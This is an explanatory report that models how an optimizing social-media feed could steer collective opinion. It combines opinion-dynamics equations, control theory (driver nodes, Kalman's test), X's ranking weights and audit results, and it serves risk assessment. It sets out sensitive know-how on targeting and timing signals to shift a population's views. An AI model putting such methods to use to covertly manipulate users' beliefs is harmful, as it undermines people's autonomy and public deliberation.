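# How Much Control an Optimizing Feed Could Gain Over Public Opinion in a Social Network

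## What is being steered, and how opinion change is modelled

Social media services such as X, Facebook, YouTube and TikTok show each user a feed, a list of posts that software called a recommender system has picked and ordered for that person. Recommender systems now select "the overwhelming majority" of what people read and watch on these services, according to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026). Such a system might shift what a whole population thinks about a question, either because its operator wants that or as a side effect of ranking posts for clicks.

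Researchers estimate how far a feed could steer public opinion by drawing on two older subjects. Opinion dynamics is the mathematics of how people's views change as they influence one another. Control theory is the branch of engineering about steering a system by acting on it and watching how it responds.

Describing what is being steered and modelling how opinions change both require expressing opinions as numbers. Here, a number between 0 and 1 represents a person's position on one question, such as a proposed tax. 0 is complete opposition, 1 is complete support, and 0.5 is the line between the two sides. This leaves out nearly everything interesting about what a person thinks, but it is enough to tell whether a population has moved, and in which direction.

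### How a feed ranks posts

Early feeds needed little ranking. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, services began by showing people posts from accounts they had subscribed to, then added resharing, which let posts spread from person to person. They have since moved towards feeds that select posts by predicted interest and depend less on which accounts a person follows. TikTok's For You page is the best-known example. Even when a feed draws only on followed accounts, the order of posts matters because few people scroll to the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

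The ranking works by prediction. For each user and each candidate post, the system estimates how likely the user is to engage with the post (like it, reply to it, share it, keep watching), turns the estimates into a score, and shows the highest scores first. X published a new version of its own code on January 20, 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and updated it in May. In the documentation for that code, X (2026) describes how the For You feed gathers candidates from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform. A neural network adapted from the language model Grok then takes in the user's history of likes, replies and shares, and predicts the probability of fifteen different actions for each candidate. The score is a weighted sum:

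score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights, so a post that would provoke them sinks.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) distinguishes predicted probabilities, which are forecasts that can be right or wrong, from weights, which the platform chooses. It reports the weights in X's earlier system: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply weight to 5.0. Suppose (the probabilities are invented) that a user has a 2% chance of replying to an angry post and a 10% chance of liking it, and a 0.5% chance of replying to a pleasant post and a 40% chance of liking it. Leaving other actions aside, the old weights give the angry post a score of 0.32 and the pleasant one 0.27. With the reply weight at 5.0, the scores are 0.15 and 0.23, so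 the pleasant post ranks first even though the user and the posts are the same.

Outsiders cannot always see such settings. When Twitter, as X was then called, released ranking code in 2023, key parameters and model weights were missing from it, as NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted in *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*

### The feed as a controller

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Control theory calls the thermostat a controller and the temperature the state of the system. A feed is also a controller if we treat users' opinions as the state. It cannot measure opinions directly, but it records behaviour that depends on them, and it acts by choosing the next posts to show.

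How well a feed can infer opinions from behaviour depends on how closely engagement follows agreement. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model a single reader of a news site who is more likely to click on articles that match her view. They assume that a reader at 0.7 on the 0-to-1 scale clicks on 70% of the supporting articles and 30% of the opposing ones, so counting clicks is enough to estimate her opinion. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, add likes, dislikes and watch time. Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, make the strongest assumption, that the feed knows every user's opinion exactly, arguing that a platform can estimate it from clicks and comments.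 This assumption is generous to the controller because, as De Pasquale and colleagues point out, people also click on things that enrage them, and such clicks indicate disagreement.

Treating a feed as a controller of opinion is the right way to judge the risk, even though platforms do not normally build their recommenders for that purpose. The score that X describes includes predicted engagement but no term for anyone's beliefs. A feed that ranks for engagement can still move opinions unintentionally, and a deliberate push would need little new machinery. De Pasquale and colleagues propose a rule that tracks how much exposure each group of posts has had and raises the scores of any group that has fallen below its target. They intend it to treat creators fairly and keep feeds diverse, and they note that posts can be grouped by ideological content. An operator could use the same rule to hold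 posts with one stance at any chosen share of the feed.

An operator would also need to know which stance each post takes. Software that reads text could determine this, and platforms are installing such software for other reasons. X now includes a service that sorts posts by category and detects spam, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) quotes Elon Musk, the platform's owner, as saying that a "lightweight version of Grok" would replace the recommendation algorithm.

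### What the feed can change

A feed has four levers on collective opinion:

- the stance shown to each user, meaning which side of the question the posts in that user's feed take;
- the prominence of particular accounts, meaning how widely the service distributes what they post;
- the links and attention between users, meaning who follows whom and how much of one person's output reaches another;
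- how open users are to influence, meaning how much weight they give to what they see as against what they already thought.

There is direct evidence that ranking alters the mix of content. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports an audit that ran 1,120 synthetic accounts on X in 2024 and compared the For You feed with the chronological feed of followed accounts. Toxic posts were 39.2% more common in the For You feed, and polarizing posts were 32.3% more common. The For You feed also amplified right-leaning posts for both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, which suggests a general tilt in the ranking rather than personalization. The audit does not measure the effect on opinion, because synthetic accounts have no opinions to change.

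Assessors should not expect a post's reach to fall in proportion to how much a feed demotes it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay includes a simulation of a post that would spread through most of a network if left alone. Lowering each user's chance of seeing the post by 10% made almost no difference, but lowering it by 20% cut the post's reach tenfold because too few people passed it on to keep it spreading. These thresholds are specific to that toy network.

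A platform can change the links between users by suggesting accounts to follow, and X lists a "who to follow" source among the inputs to its feed. A platform can also change how often one person's posts reach another without changing who follows whom. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) distinguishes its own method, which chooses what to recommend to each user, from work by Kühne and colleagues, which adjusts the strength of ties between users to reduce polarization.

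Openness is the hardest of these to picture in practice. *A Survey on Algorithmic Interventions in Opinion Dynamics* (Miyauchi, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) gives interventions on people's susceptibility their own heading, so the mathematics exists. It is much less clear what a ranking system would do to make someone more persuadable.

### What counts as moving public opinion

Moving public opinion can mean several things, and a feed may be able to do one of them easily and another hardly at all. The most ambitious target is to bring each user's opinion to a value the controller has picked for that user. This raises the question of how many people would need their own signal (the driver nodes of the next section). A more modest target is the average opinion. Miyauchi and colleagues find a large body of work on it, usually in the equivalent form of the sum of all opinions. Another target is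 the median, the opinion of the person in the middle when everyone is ranked by opinion, which shows which side of 0.5 has the majority. A controller might also want to increase or decrease the spread of opinions, measured here by the standard deviation.

An invented example with five people shows how much these can differ. Their opinions are 0.10, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.70, so three are against the tax and two are for it. One campaign moves the two supporters to 0.90 and 1.00. Another moves only the person in the middle, from 0.45 to 0.55.

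| | Average | Median | Number in favour | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.43 | 0.45 | 2 of 5 | 0.21 |
| Supporters pushed further | 0.55 | 0.45 | 2 of 5 | 0.35 |
| Middle person nudged | 0.45 | 0.55 | 3 of 5 | 0.22 |

Pushing the supporters moves the average by 0.12, past the halfway line, but the tax still loses the vote three to two. Nudging the middle person moves the average by only 0.02, and the tax wins. A report that a feed "shifted opinion by twelve points" therefore doesn't establish whether the majority changed.

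Steerability is therefore always relative to a stated target and a stated push. Here it means how far a given measure of collective opinion can move under a given limit on the push.

### Averaging: the DeGroot model

People on a social network also influence each other, so a push on one person spreads. The simplest account of how it spreads goes back to the social psychologist French in 1956, and DeGroot later generalised it as a way for a panel of experts to pool their probability estimates. At each step, every person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they pay attention to, usually including their own:

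x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Here x_i(t) is the opinion of person i at step t, and the weight w_ij is how much person i attends to person j. Each person's weights sum to 1. The full table of weights, W, is the influence network.

*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) works through a network of three people in a row, whom we can call Maya, Noor and Olek. Maya and Olek each give half their attention to themselves and half to Noor. Noor gives a third each to Maya, herself and Olek. Suppose their opinions start at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. After one step they are at 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50, after two at 0.30, 0.37 and 0.45, and eventually all three reach 0.37. This is a weighted average of the starting opinions, in which Maya and Olek each count for 2/7 and Noor for 3/7. Noor counts for more only because of her position, since both of the others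 listen to her. French called this weight social power.

Agreement of this kind is hard to avoid in the DeGroot model. If everyone gives some weight to their own view, one person whose influence reaches everyone else, directly or through other people, is enough to guarantee it. Real disputes do not end this way, and in the 1960s the psychologist Robert Abelson complained that a very broad class of models produced universal agreement. He wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get lasting division.

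The defect is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to estimate steerability. If we add a source that never changes its view, and each of the three friends gives it even a little attention, all three will eventually hold exactly the source's view. Under this model, any feed with a constant stance would eventually bring everyone to that stance.

### Stubbornness: the Friedkin–Johnsen model

Friedkin and Johnsen's remedy, from the 1990s, was to give each person an opinion of their own that does not wear away. Person i has an innate opinion s_i, the view they keep returning to, and a stubbornness a_i between 0 and 1, the weight they give to it at every step:

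x_i(t+1) = a_i s_i + (1 − a_i) Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

When a_i is 0, this is the DeGroot rule, and when a_i is 1, the person never moves from s_i. By convention, the innate opinion is usually the one a person starts with. Proskurnikov and Tempo keep the two separate, because media or past experience may have formed the innate opinion independently.

If Maya, Noor and Olek each have a stubbornness of 0.5 and innate opinions equal to their starting ones, they now settle at 0.23, 0.29 and 0.63. They have moved closer together but still disagree, and each final opinion is a weighted average of the three innate ones.

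(Anyone who goes on to the literature should check the symbols. Sprenger and colleagues write λ for stubbornness. Proskurnikov and Tempo write λ for its complement, susceptibility, and Miyauchi and colleagues write α for that.)

### Adding the feed

Sprenger and colleagues bring in the feed as an artificial user, one that everybody can attend to and that attends to nobody. Its "opinion" is the stance of the items it recommends. A person with a stubbornness of 0.5 has 0.5 left for everyone else; if a fifth of that goes to the feed, the feed gets 0.1 and other people get 0.4. Writing b_i for the peer weight, c_i for the feed weight and u_i for the stance that the feed shows person i gives the equation that the rest of the assessment uses:

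x_i(t+1) = a_i s_i + b_i Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + c_i u_i, with a_i + b_i + c_i = 1

Each lever corresponds to part of the model. The stance shown is u. Changing an account's prominence raises or lowers the weights that many people give it, which form a column of W. Changing links alters W more generally, and openness corresponds to how a, b and c divide the total.

Suppose the feed shows the three friends full support, u = 1, with a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and c = 0.1 for each of them. In the first round, Maya's innate opinion contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The opinions of the people she attends to, herself and Noor, average 0.2 and contribute 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The feed contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, so her new opinion is 0.28. Noor's new opinion is 0.10 + 0.16 + 0.10 = 0.36, and Olek's is 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.70.

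The second round repeats the calculation with the new opinions. Maya and Noor now average 0.32, so Maya moves to 0.10 + 0.128 + 0.10 = 0.328. All three average 0.447, so Noor moves to 0.379. Noor and Olek average 0.53, so Olek moves to 0.712.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Settles at | Settles at with no feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Noor | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
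| Olek | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

Most of the movement happens in the first two rounds. Pushing as hard as the scale allows, the feed has raised the average by about a tenth, and two of the three are still against. But the comparison with "no feed" is somewhat artificial, since a platform always shows its users something. If the same feed had shown full opposition, u = 0, the average would have settled at 0.32. The effect of a push is therefore the difference between the results of two feeds, and an assessor has to specify both.

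Nobody needs to run the rounds to find where opinions settle. Write A, B and C for the tables that hold everyone's a, b and c on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, I for the table with ones on its diagonal, and x(∞) for the list of final opinions. Then

x(∞) = (I − BW)⁻¹ (A s + C u)

The inverse equals I + BW + (BW)² + …, where each successive term adds one link to the chain of influence. C u is the feed's direct influence on people. BW C u is the influence that reaches them through the people they attend to, and (BW)² C u is what reaches them through the people those people attend to. With b at 0.4, each further link passes on four tenths of the influence from the previous one. The sum is finite, and opinions settle, whenever every person gives at least some weight to their innate opinion or to the feed. Sprenger and colleagues also prove that opinions that start between 0 and 1 stay in that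 range as long as the stance shown by the feed does too.

Research on changing people's innate opinions, s, is another major topic in the survey by Miyauchi and colleagues, and it is relevant to feeds even though a feed has no access to s. In the formula, s and a constant u enter in the same way, as fixed quantities that pull on a person at every step, so a result about where best to alter s usually has a counterpart about where best to aim u.

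Sprenger and colleagues model a feed that shows everyone the same stance, like a television channel. They argue that platforms cannot keep a separate model of each user and instead sort users into pools. However, X's ranking system now predicts each user's reactions from that user's own history. The later *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) lets the feed choose a stance for each user and topic, which is the safer assumption for judging risk today.

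### What the equation takes for granted

Because the weights sum to 1, the equation has another form:

x_i(t+1) − x_i(t) = a_i (s_i − x_i(t)) + b_i (peer average − x_i(t)) + c_i (u_i − x_i(t))

In the model, a person's innate opinion, the people they attend to and the feed all pull on their current opinion at once. Each pull is stronger the further its source is from that current opinion, so a post the reader already agrees with has no effect, while one from the far end of the scale moves them most.

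The evidence for attraction in general is decent. Rossi and colleagues cite face-to-face and online experiments in which people's opinions were closer together after a discussion than before it. It is harder to believe that the most distant message is the most effective. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (2026) objects that control models of recommendation typically leave out how people psychologically process what they receive. The feed weight c may also vary. In Davidson and Ye's model, how long a user watches a video depends on the user's opinion, and the watch time affects how far the video moves that opinion.

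In two other families of model, people do not move toward an average over everyone. In the voter model, each person holds one of two opinions and at each step copies a randomly chosen person among those they attend to. This suits yes-or-no questions, though Clifford and Sudbury devised the model to describe competition between species (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, *Opinion Dynamics*, 2025).

In a bounded-confidence model, people average only the opinions within a threshold distance of their own. The population can then split into clusters that no longer influence each other, and a feed that shows people opinions beyond the threshold may not change their views.

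This report still uses the linear equation as its working model because the equation can be solved exactly and because experimenters have fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen part of it to real groups. Any answer that thresholds or backfire would change needs to be rechecked.

### The order of an assessment

An assessor first specifies the outcome to test and how the feed would pursue it, since whether a feed could change the majority by choosing what stance to show and whether it could widen the spread of opinions by rearranging who sees whom have different answers. The next step is to determine whether any signal, however strong, could bring the network to the chosen state. The assessor then accounts for the limits set by bounded signals and people's stubbornness. The formulas for those limits contain a, b, c and W, which the assessor must measure on real people or borrow from studies that did.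 Experiments on live feeds provide a check, since a model that predicts large shifts where experimenters found small ones contains a wrong number. It is worth using a particular platform's figures to calculate an estimate, with a range, only after these steps.

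## Counting the people who must be driven directly

Suppose an operator can send signals to only some of the people in a network, and wants to move everyone's opinion to values it chooses. The people who must each get a separate signal are called driver nodes. Control theorists can count them efficiently, and the best-known result of this method is that a handful of people would be enough to control some social networks completely. For opinions, the count is sensitive to the model's assumptions, and can fall from nearly everyone to one person once the model lets people give some weight to their own current view. The count also has little bearing on a personalised feed, which can already signal to every user separately.

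### Kalman's rank test

The theory starts from a linear system, in which each person's next opinion is a weighted sum of current opinions plus whatever signals arrive:

x(t+1) = M x(t) + H v(t)

Here x(t) lists everyone's opinion at step t, and v(t) lists the signals. The entry in row i and column j of the table M is how much of person j's current opinion goes into person i's next one, which is b_i w_ij in the working equation. The table H records which signal reaches whom. (Control theorists usually write A and B for M and H, but those letters already stand for stubbornness and peer weight.) Innate opinions add a fixed amount at each step, which affects where opinions drift but not the directions in which signals can push them. We can therefore leave them out and let x measure how far opinions have moved from where they would be without the signals.

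A system is controllable if suitable signals can take it from any state to any other in finite time. A signal sent at the last step contributes H v to the final state. One sent a step earlier has been through a round of influence and contributes M H v, one sent before that contributes M² H v, and so on. With N people, rounds beyond the first N add no new directions. In the 1960s Rudolf Kalman showed that the system is controllable exactly when

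rank [H, MH, M²H, …, M^(N−1)H] = N

The rank of a table is the number of independent directions its columns point in. If the rank is less than N, some combination of opinions cannot be reached with any signals.

Among the three friends Maya, Noor and Olek, Noor attends to all three equally, while Maya and Olek each split their attention equally between themselves and Noor. If only Maya receives a signal, the three columns are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/3, 0) and (5/12, 5/18, 1/6). Each column has a nonzero entry for a person whose entry was zero in the earlier columns, so the rank is 3 and the operator can move the friends to any three opinions through Maya alone. If only Noor receives a signal, the columns are (0, 1, 0), (1/2, 1/3, 1/2) and (5/12, 4/9, 5/12). The first and third entries are equal in every column, so the rank is only 2. Although Noor has the most social power of the three, a signal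 to Noor moves Maya and Olek by the same amount at every step, so it cannot push their opinions apart.

### Ignoring the exact weights

Nobody knows the exact weights in a real social network. In 1974 C.-T. Lin avoided the need for them by treating each weight as either zero, where there is no link, or a free number. A network is structurally controllable if at least one choice of the free numbers passes Kalman's test, and in that case almost every choice passes. The exceptions are coincidences that a slight change in one weight removes. Noor's failure is one of these, because it happens only when Maya and Olek give their own opinions the same weight, here 1/2. If Maya's self-weight were 0.6 and her weight on Noor 0.4, the rank would be 3.

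Lin also proved that structural controllability can fail for only two reasons, which *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2016) explains in terms of the network's shape. One is that no signal can reach some person, either directly or through other people. The other is a dilation, a group of people with fewer sources of influence in total, counting both people and signals, than members.

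Lin's result can be used to check whether a given set of signals works, but not to find the smallest set that would. Trying every possible set is infeasible, because for 77 people there are about 10²³ of them. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011) proved in *Controllability of complex networks* that the size of the smallest set can instead be found by solving a standard problem in graph theory, maximum matching. A matching is a set of links in which no two start at the same person and no two end at the same person, and a maximum matching is the largest such set.

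1. Write every person's name twice, once in a left-hand column for influencing and once in a right-hand column for being influenced.
2. For each link, draw a line from the influencer's name on the left to the influenced person's name on the right.
3. Keep as many lines as possible without letting any name, on either side, have more than one. One way is to start from any selection that obeys this rule and look for a chain that begins at an unused name on the left, alternates between discarded and kept lines, and ends at an unused name on the right. Swapping kept and discarded lines along the chain adds one line to the selection. When no such chain remains, the selection is as large as it can be.
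4. Find the names on the right that have no line. These people are unmatched, and each of them must receive a separate signal.
5. If everyone is matched, choose any one person to receive a single signal.
6. Check that a chain of influence runs from some signal to every person. If it misses a closed loop of people, connect one of the existing signals to someone in the loop.

The number of driver nodes is N minus the size of the maximum matching, or 1 if that difference is zero. The intuition is that a person's opinion is a single number, so it can carry independent instructions to only one other person at a time.

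If we ignore the friends' self-weights, Maya and Noor are linked in both directions, and so are Noor and Olek. One maximum matching keeps Maya → Noor and Noor → Olek, which leaves Maya as the only driver node. Another keeps Olek → Noor and Noor → Maya, which leaves Olek. Every maximum matching gives the same number of driver nodes, but which people they are can vary.

### A star with one hub

Suppose Rosa influences four followers, Sam, Tess, Umar and Vera, who do not influence Rosa or each other. At first, nobody gives any weight to their own current opinion. All four links start at Rosa, so a matching can contain only one of them, which leaves 5 − 1 = 4 driver nodes, Rosa and any three followers. In Kalman's test with a signal to Rosa alone, the first column is nonzero only for Rosa, the second is nonzero only for the followers, in fixed proportions, and all later columns are zero. The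 rank is therefore 2 instead of the 5 needed for full control, which matches the need for three more driver nodes.

If each follower also gives some weight to their own current opinion, and the four self-weights differ, then each follower can be matched to themselves and a single signal to Rosa is enough. The followers forget at different speeds, so an operator can separate them by timing. Suppose Sam gives 0.2 to Sam's own current opinion and 0.8 to Rosa's, while Tess gives 0.6 to Tess's own and 0.4 to Rosa's. The operator wants to raise Sam's opinion by 0.10 and leave Tess's unchanged. The signal holds Rosa's opinion 0.3125 below its usual level for one step, then 0.1875 above it for the next.

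| | Sam | Tess |
|---|---|---|
| After Rosa's dip | 0.8 × (−0.3125) = −0.250 | 0.4 × (−0.3125) = −0.125 |
| After Rosa's rise | 0.2 × (−0.250) + 0.8 × 0.1875 = +0.100 | 0.6 × (−0.125) + 0.4 × 0.1875 = 0 |

Controllability requires only that opinions reach the chosen values, not that they stay there. If Rosa goes back to normal, Sam's shift falls to 0.02 one step later.

If all the self-weights are the same, the trick stops working because everyone forgets at the same speed. This is one of the coincidences that structural controllability ignores, so the matching still gives one driver node when the true number is four. The correct count for known weights comes from a method called exact controllability, which Liu and Barabási also describe. It uses the eigenvalues of M. An eigenvalue λ is a number for which some pattern of opinions, left alone, keeps its shape and is simply multiplied by λ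 at each step. Patterns that share an eigenvalue fade in step with one another, and each needs its own signal. The number of driver nodes is therefore the largest number of independent patterns that share one eigenvalue:

number of driver nodes = the largest value, over all eigenvalues λ, of N − rank(M − λI)

When everyone in the star has a self-weight of 0.5, subtracting 0.5 from each diagonal entry of the table leaves non-zero entries only in Rosa's column. The resulting table has rank 1, so 5 − 1 = 4 people must be driven directly.

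| Weight the followers give their own current opinions | Driver nodes |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| 0.5 for all four | 4 |
| 0.3 for two of them, 0.6 for the other two | 2 |
| Four different values | 1 |

In this star the count is simply the size of the largest group of followers with the same self-weight.

### Driver nodes in real networks

Liu and colleagues applied the matching procedure to 37 real networks. They expected gene-regulation networks, which evolved to control cells, to need few driver nodes, and social networks to need many. But several of the social networks needed few. The table gives their figures, except the one for Wikipedia talk pages, which comes from *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (Nepusz and Vicsek, 2011) and was calculated by the same method. Nepusz and Vicsek also list what a link means in each dataset, and they reversed the links where necessary so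 that A → B always means that A influences B.

| Network | Size | Meaning of a link A → B | Driver nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of a manufacturing company | 77 | B turned to A for advice | 1.3% |
| Staff of a consulting company | 46 | B turned to A for advice | 4.3% |
| Slashdot, a technology news site | 82,168 | B trusts A | 4.5% |
| Prison inmates | 67 | B trusts A | 13.4% |
| College students | 32 | B trusts A | 18.8% |
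| An online student community | 1,899 | A sent emails to B | 32.3% |
| Epinions, a consumer review site | 75,888 | B trusts A | 54.9% |
| Votes among Wikipedia users | 7,115 | B voted on A | 66.6% |
| Wikipedia talk pages | 2,394,385 | A edited B's talk page | 96.8% |
| Genes of *E. coli* | 418 | A regulates B | 75.1% |
| Genes of yeast | 4,441 | A regulates B | 96.5% |

Controlling the manufacturing company's network would require driving only one person out of 77 directly, while the yeast network would require driving 96.5% of its genes. But the contrast between social and genetic networks depends heavily on small workplaces where most people are connected. The online networks require between 4.5% and 96.8%, a range that includes the percentages for the genetic networks. The table has no figure for a modern feed's follower network. Nepusz and Vicsek studied a Twitter dataset of 41.7 million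 users, in which A → B means that B follows A, but gave no driver fraction for it under this method.

Reversing every link does not change the number of driver nodes, because it only swaps the left-hand and right-hand columns in the matching, but it does change which people they are. An assessor who downloads a file of "A follows B" links and forgets to reverse them will count the driver nodes correctly but misidentify them.

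The number of links each person has explains most of the variation in the driver fraction. When Liu and colleagues rewired the Epinions network while preserving each person's number of incoming and outgoing links, the driver fraction rose only from 54.9% to 60.6%. When they rewired it completely at random, the fraction fell to 0.1%. Slashdot was an exception, with its driver fraction rising from 4.5% to 27.8% under the same link-preserving rewiring. *Diversity of structural controllability of complex networks with given degree sequence* (2019) also reports that link counts don't fix the number of driver nodes. Networks with the same link counts as the prison network could have anywhere from 7 to 30, and the real one has 9.

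Fewer people must be driven directly when the network is denser. In a large network with links placed at random, the driver fraction falls roughly as e^(−k/2), where k is the average number of links per person, incoming plus outgoing. Going from 10 links to 20 cuts it from about 0.7% to 0.005%. The fraction is higher when links are spread unequally. In many real networks, the share of people with n links falls off as n^(−γ), so a few people are hubs with very many links. The smaller γ is, the larger the hubs are. With 20 links on average, the corresponding formula gives a driver fraction of about 0.7% for γ = 3 and 3.6% for γ = 2.5. As γ approaches 2, nearly everyone becomes a driver node, for the same reason as in Rosa's star: too many people depend on the same few influencers. These formulas hold for large k, so they are better for comparing networks than for predicting a count.

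Missing data can matter even more, because a sample that leaves out many links makes people look harder to reach than they are. *Diversity of structural controllability of complex networks with given degree sequence* reports 10,577 driver nodes, or 94%, in an extract of Slashdot friendship links covering 11,227 users. Liu and colleagues found 4.5% for the larger network.

### Why driver nodes tend to avoid hubs

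Liu and colleagues divided the people in model networks into three equal groups by number of links. Driver nodes were much more common in the group with the fewest links than among the hubs. In the real networks, too, driver nodes had about the average number of links or fewer.

This follows from the matching. Someone who attends to many people is very likely to be matched through one of them, and so doesn't need a separate signal. Someone who attends to only one person, whom many others also attend to, will probably be left unmatched. An important exception on social media is an account that follows nobody. It has no incoming links, so it is always a driver node, as Rosa was, even if it has millions of followers.

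Popular accounts still matter to a campaign, because hubs are often the better targets for moving the average opinion. That is a different problem from finding the driver nodes, who are the people whose opinions an operator cannot set independently through anyone else. Many driver nodes influence hardly anyone.

The tendency also depends on each person sending the same thing to everyone. Nepusz and Vicsek analysed networks in which a person can send different information along each link, as in private messages. In that case, driver nodes tend to be people with many outgoing links. The share of driver nodes falls from 96.5% to 3.4% for the yeast genes, but rises from 1.3% to 59.7% for the manufacturing company and from 4.5% to 32.3% for Slashdot. Public posts fit the original assumption better, but a feed that shows different followers different posts from the same account makes the network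 somewhat more like private messaging.

Changing the goal also reverses the ranking. In *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics*, Zañudo, Yang and Albert (2016) required only that a controller be able to bring a network to any state where it could settle by itself. They allowed influence to be nonlinear and assumed that the controller completely overrides the states of the people it controls. The controller must then override at least one person in every feedback loop and everyone who has no incoming links. This meant overriding 1% to 18% of nodes in gene-regulation networks, more than 21% in social networks, and more than half in networks inside organisations. Workplaces with dense mutual ties, the easiest cases for Liu and colleagues, are among the hardest here because they have so many loops. This second goal is more relevant when opinions can settle into several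 stable arrangements, whereas the linear working equation normally has only one for a given constant feed.

### The objection from self-dynamics

The high counts in the table depend on the assumption that people's opinions stay the same unless something influences them. In the continuous-time model of Liu and colleagues, a node with no link to itself keeps its state until something moves it. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, object that real systems rarely behave like this. Proteins break down and neurons return to rest, each at its own rate. Adding such a tendency to the model gives every node a link to itself. These self-links form a complete matching, so one signal is enough for any arrangement of links between nodes.

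Cowan and colleagues call this conclusion "neither reasonable nor practical for real-world networks" and take it as a reason to doubt that structural controllability is the right tool. They concede that ignoring self-dynamics may be reasonable over periods too short for those dynamics to have much effect.

A single signal may have to be sent to several people, because everyone in the network must either receive it directly or be downstream of someone who does. In Rosa's star, only Rosa has to receive it, but in a network of many separate groups, at least one person in each group must.

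Liu and Barabási reply that self-links cannot be treated as numbers that vary independently if they all have the same weight. Adding the same self-weight to everyone leaves the rank in Kalman's test unchanged, so the count is the same as it was without self-links. The count also does not depend on whether opinions change in steps or continuously, because switching from steps to continuous change subtracts 1 from every self-weight. If only some people have the self-weight, the count falls until their share reaches half, then rises again.

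For opinion models, the count therefore depends on whether people differ in how much weight they give their own current view. In the working equation, that weight is b_i w_ii, which is the person's diagonal entry in M. Stubbornness adds nothing to the diagonal because it is a weight on the innate opinion, which is fixed. If everyone gives a third of their peer attention to themselves, a person with a peer weight of 0.3 has a diagonal entry of 0.1, and a person with a peer weight of 0.6 has 0.2. Differences in stubbornness are therefore enough to make the self-weights differ. People almost always give some weight to their own current view, and those weights are unlikely to be exactly equal, so the realistic structural count for an opinion network is close to one signal.

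Cowan and colleagues first prove their result for a single signal connected to every node. Sprenger and colleagues use the same arrangement to model a feed that shows all its users the same stance. This leads to the absurd conclusion that, in theory, an operator could bring millions of users to millions of different chosen opinions just by varying that one stance over time.

The star shows the problem with this. Suppose Sam and Tess have self-weights of 0.50 and 0.51 instead of 0.2 and 0.6, and give the rest of their weight to Rosa. To raise Sam's opinion by 0.10 in two steps without moving Tess's, the signal would have to push Rosa's opinion 20 below its usual level and then 10.2 above it. This is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the system passes Kalman's test. Cowan and colleagues argue that whether a system is "almost uncontrollable" matters more than whether it is controllable,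 which seems right for opinions, since a network of a million people will contain a great many pairs with self-weights this close. The usual measure of how hard a system is to control is control energy, the total squared size of the signals.

### People who notice they are being steered

In *Controllability of Social Networks and the Strategic Use of Random Information*, Cremonini and Casamassima (2017) raise the more basic objection that structural controllability is neither necessary nor sufficient for influencing a society. It is unnecessary because hardly anyone needs to take a population from an arbitrary state to an exact one. Someone who wants to influence opinion usually wants to turn it away from one course and towards another, and will accept any of many outcomes.

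Counting driver nodes is insufficient partly because the operator may be unable to use the ones the theory picks out. Celebrities may charge more than a campaign can afford. Enlisting large numbers of ordinary users may then be the only practical strategy, whichever people the matching selects. Cremonini and Casamassima simulated enlisting celebrities and enlisting many ordinary users by introducing random new topics to selected people in an artificial network where people learn by asking each other questions. Either strategy could substantially change who communicated with whom and how knowledge spread. This is evidence that influence does not require the theoretically best set of people, although the simulation concerned knowledge and interests more than opinions on a disputed question.

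Cremonini and Casamassima give most weight to the fact that people "observe, judge, and possibly react" to attempts at control. Unlike genes, people may resent a signal. They point to advertising campaigns that their audiences turned against and to the criticism of an experiment that Facebook ran on its users. In the working equation, the feed weight c_i would then depend on how the user regards the push. The weight could drop to zero once the push became obvious, or the user could start moving in the opposite direction, which a linear model with positive weights cannot represent.

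It is unclear how much protection this offers against a feed. An audience can see an advertisement, but a change in ranking consists mostly of posts that users never see, and they have no neutral feed to compare with their own. The objection is stronger against a plan like the one for Sam and Tess, which depends on sudden swings, than against a small and steady tilt.

### Using a driver count in an assessment

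A personalised feed already has a separate signal for every user. In the working equation, each user with a positive feed weight c_i receives their own u_i, so the first block of Kalman's table alone has rank N. An assessor can skip the matching because every user is driven directly. The limits on this operator are how far u_i can go and how much weight users give it.

The count is more useful for controllers with less access. An advertiser, a foreign influence campaign or a feed that sorts its users into a few pools has fewer signals than there are people. So does a platform that wants to influence people who do not use it, since their feed weight is zero and it can reach them only through friends who are users. In these cases, it is best to run Kalman's test with plausible weights to find which combinations of opinions the signals cannot change. For example, if two people listen to the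 same sources with the same weights, no signal sent through those sources can make their opinions diverge.

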